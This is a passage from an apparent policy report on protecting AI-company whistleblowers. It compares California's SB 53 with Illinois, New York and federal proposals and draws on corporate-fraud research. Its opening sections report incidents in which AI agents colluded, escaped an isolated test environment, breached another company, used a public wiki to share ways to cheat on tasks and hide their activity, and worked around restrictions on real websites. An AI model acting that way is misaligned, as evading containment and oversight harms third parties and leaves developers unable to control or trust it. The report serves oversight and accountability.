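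OpenAI gave a much fuller account in a technical report in late August, which Washenko (2026) covered in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI wrote that it had run the tests in an isolated environment and switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. In May, well before the attack, AI agents started communicating with one another through Artifactory, a software tool on OpenAI's internal network. In early July they compromised the tool and caused an outage. They then exploited another flaw in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face.

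If staff understood what the agents were doing in May, or traced the outage to them in early July, they had evidence that the isolation was failing before another company was harmed. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) says that OpenAI had caught the agents colluding and still failed to monitor their reasoning. House Democrats later wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. Some insiders may therefore have known about the weakness, but the public did not hear about it from them.

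It is still unclear when OpenAI discovered the attack. One section of its technical report describes how the company "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Both could be true if staff noticed strange activity on their own network without realising it had spread to another company's. The engineers who received the first alerts could say what they understood and when.

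### Incidents that outsiders found

In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. OpenAI agents had turned the site into a message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the activity to May and June.

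The researchers identified the likely developer without help from an insider. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs linked much of the activity to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed OpenAI employees visiting the site repeatedly after the episode. These visits suggested that some staff knew about the edits, but Reuters needed its unnamed sources to report when they found out and whether they had told management.

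Koch and his co-authors list later incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the delays in disclosure: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Bot Mutiny reports that the Wikimedia Foundation blamed agents it believed were OpenAI's for unapproved edits to its wikis and a failed attempt to exploit a note-taking tool.

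OpenAI found some of the incidents itself. It has been reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and in early October it notified the government of New South Wales that its agents had accessed a state website. The size of the review suggests a limit on what employees could have reported earlier, since much of this activity may have been in logs that nobody had read.

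Anthropic has also reported failures of its own. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, the company wrote that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Disclosing the failures was more candid than waiting for a victim to complain, but Anthropic wasn't always quick to do so. According to Fortune, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

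Sometimes a company's own documents are enough to expose a contradiction. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI models that nobody can monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its paper described as harder to monitor. The Midas Project also used only published documents to start the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

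Outsiders found these problems because the problems left traces outside the company. Hugging Face could see an intruder on its systems, and anyone could read the edits on the wiki. A company leaves no such trace when it discards three bad test runs or releases a model before an evaluator has finished. The incidents of 2026 therefore show that victims and researchers can catch some failures, mostly of containment, without an insider. They provide little evidence of how often developers misreport tests, which outsiders are much less likely to detect.

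### Who prompted a correction

Of the insiders' claims described here, only the one about the Indian test led a company to publicly withdraw an earlier statement about a safety practice. A former employee exposed that error by talking to a newspaper. In its note on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained how it interpreted its own framework but did not concede that it had broken a promise. OpenAI also disclosed new information about the Hugging Face breach after the victim had announced it.

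Companies may also correct mistakes before anyone outside notices. For example, an evaluator might tell her manager that a draft system card contains the wrong figure, and the manager might fix it before publication. That is probably the best outcome an internal report can have, but it would leave no public evidence that the report had made a difference.

### Reports that nobody can count

The few public cases may not reflect how often employees report gaps. The Attorney General's first annual summary of covered employees' reports is not due until 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell how many reports, if any, the office has received. An employee's tip could also have contributed to the state's investigation of OpenAI without appearing in the complaint.

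The public cases are also a poor sample of what employees know. A warning about human extinction is more likely to make the news than a complaint about the date of a biology test, even if the complaint would be more useful to a regulator checking whether a filing was true. Well-known companies also attract more coverage. OpenAI appears most often in the table, which could reflect how many reporters follow it as well as how it behaves.

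Surveys could help show whether employees stay silent because they have nothing to report or because they don't trust the available channels. There is little evidence so far. In a 2025 survey, AIWI asked people inside frontier AI companies about reporting channels. One respondent wanted a dedicated channel where employees could be sure that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". Another thought such a channel would make whistleblowing more routine. AIWI concluded that insiders "urgently" need a specialised place to take their concerns.

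The first answer is plausible given the later dismissals at OpenAI, where the company and its former staff disagree about what the rules allowed. But AIWI did not report in its announcement how many people responded or how it recruited them. Its finding that no respondent from a frontier company had much confidence in the government is uncertain for the same reason.

The number of respondents makes a large difference. If AIWI had picked ten employees at random and none of them trusted the government, up to about a quarter of all employees could still trust it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If none of 100 randomly chosen employees trusted it, the upper limit would fall to about 3 per cent. If the respondents chose themselves, neither calculation would be valid, however many there were.

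The survey is also too old to show whether employees trust the new arrangements, because AIWI carried it out before SB 53 took effect and before the EU extended the Whistleblower Directive to the AI Act.

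## What other industries show about employees exposing false filings

The public record in AI is too thin to show how often employees expose false filings. In other industries, researchers have studied fraud for decades and can draw on hundreds of cases that were eventually uncovered. Most of those cases involve money rather than safety tests, but they are similar in that a company tells outsiders something a few of its employees know is wrong.

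### Who brings corporate fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that involved small or foreign companies or looked frivolous, which left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed the problem first. The frauds are alleged, because the companies nearly always settled without admitting anything.

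Employees exposed 17 per cent of the 152 frauds brought to light by someone other than the company's management or board. That was more than any other group, but others still exposed about five in six. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 14 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

The true share may be higher, because Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. They also couldn't rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only discovered frauds. It can't show what share of all frauds employees expose, and it misses those that insiders stopped before the public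 heard about them.

Money seems to make a large difference to whether employees expose fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their staff can sue under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Employees in the sample who sued successfully collected $46.7 million on average. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the research, reports that economic theory also predicts that rewards strengthen incentives but may have unwanted side effects.

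Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In 45 per cent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. These figures probably understate the danger, since people who expected the worst treatment had the most reason to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, had any effect, though their data covered only about the first two years after it passed.

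Employees play a larger role in more recent figures. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees. Multiplying the two suggests that employees' tips uncovered about 24 per cent of the cases.

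But most of these cases involved employees stealing from their employer, so the company was the victim and wanted to catch the culprit. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, the category that most resembles a false safety filing. Those frauds typically lasted 24 months before anyone detected them, twice the median for all cases. Fraud examiners also chose which cases to submit, and those may differ from the ones they left out.

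### Reports that stay inside the company

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses nearly two million internal reports from a company that runs reporting systems for more than 1,000 public American firms. Firms with more reports faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less.

Their summary of an earlier version, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), links an increase of one standard deviation in a firm's use of its internal whistleblowing system to 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less in settlements. They found no evidence that more employees went to regulators at firms that used their internal systems heavily.

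The researchers think that reports help managers fix problems early. That is plausible, but well-run firms may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch did find that firms with weaker governance used their systems less. Many of the reports concerned harassment, theft or workplace safety. An AI company could handle those well and still ignore an evaluator who says a published test result is wrong.

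The study does give a company's directors a reason not to treat an unused reporting channel as good news.

### Ranbaxy's drug data

Dinesh Thakur's case shows how much an insider can add to an official inspection. The Indian company Ranbaxy sold generic drugs worldwide. To approve them, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the company's own data, including tests of whether each drug worked like the branded version and stayed effective until its expiry date.

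In August 2004 Thakur's manager, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to compare Ranbaxy's real manufacturing data with what it had told regulators. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), an investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, reports that Thakur's team found the company had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. In other cases it had invented data or submitted results from a different product. For some American applications, it had tested small research batches and presented them as the much larger batches that the FDA required.

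Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and informing regulators. When the directors didn't support him, he resigned within two days. Thakur stayed until April 2005, when the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says the company planted the evidence on his computer.

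That August, Thakur wrote to regulators under a false name. He got no answer, because the letter lacked the detail and authority to make officials act. He then wrote directly to the head of the FDA and agreed to a conference call. Ten days after the call, the agency announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy drug, an AIDS medicine for children. An official explained that the approval predated Thakur's first contact and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

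FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. They returned in February 2006, after Thakur had told them what to look for. In five days they found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that the chambers for testing how drugs age were full of samples with no logbooks. They also took samples of an acne drug, which broke down well before its expiry date. Thakur's information may not explain the whole difference, because the agency was already suspicious by the second visit. But the second team found these problems even though the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice and, according to Thakur, executives had spent the weeks before the visit producing false records.

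The consequences for Ranbaxy came slowly. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter in June 2006, an import ban on drugs from two plants in September 2008, and a formal action in February 2009 over the reliability of data from Paonta Sahib. In 2012, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* reported the government's findings that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist. Under the decree, Ranbaxy had to pay outside experts to audit its applications and had to withdraw any that contained false data.

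In May 2013, almost eight years after Thakur's first letter, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), says the subsidiary admitted making material false statements to the FDA, selling adulterated drugs and failing to file required reports. It paid $500 million, including a criminal fine and forfeiture totaling $150 million, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). No executive faced charges. Thakur received $48.6 million under the False Claims Act, Business Standard reported.

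Meanwhile, the FDA had let Ranbaxy keep selling many of its drugs. In November 2011 it let the company sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and sales reached $600 million in six months. That was more than the whole settlement, although the profit would have been smaller. Thakur's evidence exposed the false filings, but for years it did little to stop the company from benefiting from its approvals.

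### Twitter's security

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, had a harder claim to prove. Since 2011, Twitter had been under a US Federal Trade Commission order that banned it from misleading users about security and required it to run a comprehensive security programme, which outside assessors had to review every two years. Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022, after he had complained internally that executives had given a board committee misleading information about security.

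In July 2022 he told the Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department that Twitter had never complied with the order. He alleged that about half of its employees had access to live systems holding users' data and about half of its servers ran outdated software. Twitter called this a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

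Officials could, in principle, easily check some of these claims by counting the employees with access. It was less clear whether the figures breached the order, which required safeguards reasonable for a company of Twitter's size but did not set a maximum number of people with access. Zatko testified in the Senate that September and said that the Commission relied too much on companies' assessments of themselves. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, added the allegations to his court case but completed the purchase in October, before a trial could test them. Zatko's complaint drew public attention within weeks but led to nothing like Ranbaxy's guilty plea.

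### A cybersecurity score at Georgia Tech

American defence contractors must protect sensitive government data with 110 security controls and report a score for how many they have put in place. In December 2020 Georgia Tech, a university that does military research, reported a score of 98 out of 110.

Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former members of the university's cybersecurity team, sued under the False Claims Act in July 2022. After investigating, the government joined the case in 2024. It alleged that the score described a "fictitious" campus-wide system rather than a real one that would hold defence data. A laboratory that researched cyber defence had also allegedly run without antivirus software until December 2021.

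Georgia Tech replied that the rules didn't apply because its research involved no protected information. In September 2025 its research corporation settled for $875,000 without admitting liability, and the two men received $201,250. The case took just over three years, less than half as long as Ranbaxy's. But even with a numbered list of controls and a score, the two sides could still argue over which systems the rules covered.

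### Protection in the laboratory

Field studies can't count false filings that nobody discovers, or reliably separate true reports from false ones. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, could do both because they staged the misconduct in an experiment. They recruited 648 people, nearly all students in Hamburg, for a game with several versions. In each round, an employer could break a rule for profit, which harmed a third party. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report it, truthfully or not. A prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived and decided whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

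Some employees were less productive than the worker who would replace them, so the employer gained by dismissing them, while others were more productive. In one version of the game nobody had protection, and in another the employer could not dismiss anyone who had made a report.

| | No protection | Protection for everyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
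| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led to more true reports but also many more false ones, mostly from employees who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Prosecutors then investigated a smaller share of reports, so more misconduct escaped detection even though employees reported more of it. Protection did not significantly reduce how often employers broke the rule.

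False reports were only part of the reason. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. False reports became rare, and 76 per cent of reports were true, more than in the version without protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79 per cent of them. They may have underestimated how reliable reports were once the law protected whistleblowers.

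The experiment probably exaggerates how often real employees would lie. A false report in the game guaranteed a job and carried no penalty, whereas an engineer who invents a safety violation risks their reputation and future work. The game also treated every report as reasonable, but SB 53 doesn't protect someone who knows an accusation is false. The finding about prosecutors is more relevant to AI, because California's officials can also leave a report uninvestigated.

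### When an investigation identifies the employee

Officials could investigate every report, but this can also discourage people from reporting. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies this problem with a mathematical model of an official, a wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower.

Suppose only one engineer knows that a company faked a test. If officials investigate whenever they receive a report, and never otherwise, the company can infer from an investigation that she talked, even without seeing the report. It can warn her that she will lose her job if an investigator asks about the test, and she has good reason to believe it. She therefore stays silent, no investigator comes, and the company never has to carry out the threat.

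In the model, officials do better if they respond less predictably. Suppose they investigate 70 per cent of the companies they receive reports about and 30 per cent of the others, and that the engineer would report in one case out of five. Of every 100 companies, officials would investigate 14 because of a report and 24 without one. A company under investigation would know only that there was a 37 per cent chance its engineer had reported it. If it punished her, it would usually be punishing someone who had kept quiet, so its threat would give her less reason to keep quiet.

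Protecting the engineer this way requires officials to ignore some true reports and spend time on companies nobody has accused. The lower rate of investigation in the Hamburg experiment gave employees no such protection, because employers could see who had reported.

SB 53 sets up no routine inspections, so the Attorney General has little way to hide that the office is questioning a company because of an employee's report. FDA inspectors could hide Thakur's role more easily, because drug companies expect FDA visits and he had already left his employer.

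### An estimate of how many gaps employees might expose

Nobody has the data to calculate how many disclosure gaps AI employees will expose, but invented numbers can show which steps matter most. Suppose five people know about a gap and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 41 per cent.

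Now suppose that half of the reported gaps involve an alleged violation of the law, and that officials confirm half of those. Officials then confirm a quarter of the reported gaps, which is about 10 per cent of all gaps. If 30 people know about a gap, at least one of them will almost certainly report it, but the share of all gaps confirmed rises only to about 24 per cent. It can't exceed 25 per cent however many people know, because more reports of the same gap don't make it more likely to pass those two steps. For example, if the company never promised to run a test, a report that it skipped the test fails no matter how many people make it.

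Greater willingness to report therefore helps most when few people know about a gap. If each person's chance of reporting doubles to 20 per cent, the share of gaps confirmed rises from 10 to 17 per cent with five people, but only from 24 to 25 per cent with 30. Clearer rules help whether few or many people know. If 80 per cent of reported gaps involved an alleged violation instead of 50 per cent, the share confirmed would rise from 10 to 16 per cent with five people and from 24 to 38 per cent with 30.

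The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that people decide independently. Colleagues hear the same rumours, see the same dismissals and often have the same manager. Suppose that employees at half of all companies are too frightened to report, while each employee at the other half has a 20 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance is still 10 per cent, but it is less likely that at least one person at a given company reports.

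| Who knows, and how they decide | At least one report | Gap confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, independently | 41% | 10% |
| 30 people, independently | 96% | 24% |
| 5 people, with shared fear | 34% | 8% |
| 30 people, with shared fear | 50% | 12% |

Adding 25 more witnesses helps much less when fear is shared, because in half of the companies all 30 stay silent. One visible dismissal could also silence all the witnesses at a company that had been open. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the fear would affect many possible reports at once.

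People may also be reluctant to report alone. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a person who might abuse several victims and found that when the punishment is severe, each victim is more willing to report if others do too. In their model, officials can then learn almost nothing from the reports, and abuse can become more likely. Employees who have seen the same test logs differ from separate victims, but they might still wait for someone else to go first.

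### Vague standards and large shareholdings

Thakur could prove his case because the FDA required specific tests and Ranbaxy either had the data or didn't. An AI employee who reports that the company skipped a promised test is in a similar position, but one who reports a breach of a vague commitment is in a position closer to Zatko's. The AI industry also has no agreed equivalent of the 110 controls in the Georgia Tech case. If only one reported gap in ten involved an alleged violation, the estimated share that officials confirm would fall to 2 per cent with five people and 5 per cent with 30.

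Rewards may not carry over well to AI companies either. The False Claims Act pays people who help the government recover money. A developer that misleads California about a safety test has not necessarily cheated the government out of money, so its employees might have no claim unless the false statement was connected to a government contract or payment.

AI employees may also have more to lose if the truth comes out. Some economists expect staff who own shares or options to watch for fraud more carefully, as other investors do. Dyck and colleagues tested this by treating employees as investors at companies where the average holding of stock options exceeded $6,699 per person, but this did not change their results. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he put at risk equity worth nearly 300 times that threshold.

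A holding of that size could easily discourage an employee from reporting. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the company's shares fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the exposure. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 from such a fall, even if the company never found out who made the report. News of a skipped safety test might move the price much less than news of false accounts. But retaliation law couldn't compensate the employee for the loss, because it would come from the market's reaction rather than punishment by the employer.

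## Choices for lawmakers

Other legislatures have made some of these choices differently from California. Illinois has passed a close copy of SB 53 that adds recipients for employees' reports, New York has a similar disclosure law, and a US Senate bill would protect AI workers nationwide.

### Illinois, New York and the federal bill

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The act repeats most of SB 53, including the definition of a covered employee and the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts a year later. During 2027, an employee can therefore report a false statement about catastrophic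 risk as a breach of Illinois law, but not a company's failure to follow its safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does but appears to contain no employee protections. Workers there will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader than California's. The New York law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects warnings of a serious danger to public health or safety even if only one person could be hurt.

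The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just frontier developers. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

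Lawmakers could protect AI company employees who report safety concerns to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

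Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, sponsor the bill, which the Senate referred to its health and labour committee in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman to back it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered their best chance of a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Nothing indicates that Congress had enacted the whistleblower protections by early December. The separate bill will lapse unless it passes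 before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would do little for employees who want to report a disclosure gap. A company that breaks its SB 53 framework violates state law, but the only legal violations the bill covers are federal. The employee would have to show that the gap also involved a serious danger or breached a federal rule, such as the ban on misleading shareholders. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis co-written by AIWI's founder, support the bill but recommend extending it to cover violations of state AI laws. They concede that this would complicate the bill legally.

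### Whether federal law could displace state protections

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since that month and argues that Trump can't override state laws by order alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

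The more direct threat is a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as related to AI development. SB 53's disclosure duties could easily fit that description, and so could its whistleblower section, which applies only to frontier developers.

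California's general whistleblower rule is more likely to survive federal preemption because it applies to every employer. But it protects reports of violations, and without SB 53, skipping a safety test might not violate any law. Grassley's bill contains no preemption clause, so it wouldn't displace SB 53 on its own. If Congress passed it together with the Obernolte–Trahan draft, more workers would have protection, but state law might no longer hold companies to their safety promises.

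### Contractors and outside evaluators

Illinois has covered many contractors since January 2025, when *Public Act 103-0867* revised the state's Whistleblower Act. A contractor counts as an employee unless they work free of the company's control, have an independent business, and do the work outside the company's usual business or off its premises. A red-teamer whom the developer supervises every day would qualify, but a freelancer who tests models from her own office for several clients might not.

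Staff of outside evaluation organisations are harder to protect because the developer doesn't employ them and may not even pay their organisation. Gitau and colleagues note that these researchers may see a developer report results selectively or design a test that is bound to understate what a model can do. They propose protecting anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud as a warning against narrow definitions. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

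Developers mostly choose whether to give outside evaluators access, and might admit fewer if each could sue them. Lawmakers can address this by making some outside access compulsory, as Illinois will for auditors. Companies could also object that the law would give legal claims to outsiders who know their secrets, but that objection is weak if the law protects only reports to officials.

### Serious dangers below 50 deaths

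Suppose tests show that a coding agent sometimes disables alarms in hospital software, and an engineer thinks this could kill ten patients. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 doesn't protect her warning, because the harm she fears falls below the law's threshold. Illinois copied that threshold into SB 315, but the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who warns a government agency in good faith of a "substantial and specific danger". That act would protect the engineer even if she had no safety role.

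Business groups argued in California that researchers disagree about risk and that terms like these are too vague. A lower threshold would probably produce more mistaken reports. But Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. The higher threshold is also uncertain, because the engineer can hardly calculate whether 10 or 60 people would die.

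Grassley's bill uses the lower standard but adds the condition that someone failed to respond appropriately to the danger. If the company had put a warning about alarms in the user manual, it could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the condition because it is undefined and would make employees prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Keeping the condition might give companies time to fix a problem, but officials could consider a company's response without making the employee's protection depend on it.

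### An agency that can understand the report

SB 315 lets covered employees report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, as well as to the recipients California allows. Developers must send incident reports to the agency and the Illinois Attorney General, and the agency also receives their summaries of risks from internal use. If an employee tells the agency that a summary is false, officials can compare the two accounts without asking the company for anything. In California, the employee's report and the summary would go to different offices.

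The agency may also be able to afford specialists, because SB 315 requires large developers to pay the costs of administering the law. The agency must publish a list of registered large developers, so employees can check whether their company is on it.

But an emergency agency may lack expertise in AI. SB 315 doesn't require the agency to hire engineers, nor does it give the agency power to stop a release. Because two state offices receive reports, each might assume the other is investigating. The EU's AI Office is closer to an expert recipient, since it supervises the models and can test them.

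The Illinois law also seems to contain a drafting error about confidentiality. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 doesn't concern employees. A judge might correct the error or apply another exemption, but employees would be safer if legislators fixed it.

### Protecting disclosure to the public

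SB 315 may also protect some employees who talk to the press. It adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of SB 315. The Act's older clauses protect reports to particular recipients, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new sentence names none. An employee could argue that the Illinois General Assembly knew how to limit the recipients and chose not to.

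A company would answer that SB 315 separately lists who can receive reports from covered employees, and that legislators who tried to keep reports confidential can't have meant to allow leaks. Until a court decides, relying on the sentence without legal advice is risky. The sentence also covers only violations, so the engineer worried about hospital alarms couldn't use it to warn the public of a lawful danger. Most AI developers' staff work outside Illinois, and Illinois courts generally presume that the state's laws don't apply elsewhere.

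Gitau and colleagues propose a clearer rule on public disclosure for the federal bill. Its conditions are close to the EU's, except that employees could go public if an internal report alone brought no adequate action. Employees still could not disclose classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule would be unprecedented in the United States.

A journalist may publish details that help someone get past a safeguard, and nobody can reverse that. An employee can also misjudge whether a danger is imminent. But if officials ignore a correct report, the employee has no lawful way in California to warn the people who rely on the filing. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by protecting the disclosure of only what the public needs to understand the breach.

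### Paying for reports

Neither SB 315 nor Grassley's bill rewards employees for reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Evidence from healthcare fraud suggests that rewards can bring in more reports.

Copying the percentages into SB 53 would do little to offset an employee's loss of equity. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost seven times that in equity. Illinois allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, so the largest reward there would be $900,000. A state that wanted to offset the loss of equity would need higher penalties or a separate fund.

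Rewards could also tempt an employee to let a small problem grow, or to report it to the state before telling a manager who could fix it quickly. Lawmakers could limit both effects by paying only for confirmed violations and by giving full credit to employees who tried the internal channel first. Employees who warned of dangerous but lawful practices, such as a risky training method, would still get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

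Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a whistleblower who wins a retaliation case their unvested shares early. They compare the incentive to the Commission's reward programme. Accelerated vesting would cost the state nothing but would help only those who had already suffered retaliation.

### Making retaliation more expensive

California can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating. Illinois isn't much tougher on retaliation. Its new law fines companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but that penalty doesn't cover retaliation. Under Illinois's Whistleblower Act, an employee who wins can get lost pay, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages and a $10,000 civil penalty. The state's Attorney General can also issue subpoenas and sue on the employee's behalf, and retaliation is a misdemeanour.

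For the federal bill, Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million could pay up to $5 million, 500 times California's maximum. They also propose prison terms of up to one year for individuals who knowingly retaliate, and up to five years in aggravated cases.

Heavy penalties could make managers afraid to discipline anyone who has filed a report, even for real misconduct. In the Hamburg experiment, workers who expected to lose their jobs filed false reports to gain protection. These risks are a reason to keep the company's right to prove it had an independent motive for disciplining a worker, and to reserve prison for deliberate retaliation. They are a weaker argument against fines that companies can weigh against their revenue.

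Compensation matters to employees as much as fines do. According to Gitau and colleagues, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts haven't settled whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a year out of work would give an engineer with median pay about what she would have earned anyway. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

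They also propose three changes that would help before a case is over:

- a court would presume retaliation if the company punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California's SB 497 does for some employment claims;
- a judge could protect the employee's job during the case, as SB 53 already allows;
- workers on visas could stay in the country and keep working while their complaint was pending.

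Illinois already treats a threat to contact immigration authorities as retaliation. Grassley's bill doesn't mention immigration, though some immigrant employees who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country.

### What auditors and embedded evaluators can find

From January 2028, Illinois law will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor will check compliance with the disclosure section of SB 315, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on false statements. The audit will not check whether the models are safe, so a company that promises very little can pass if it keeps its promise.

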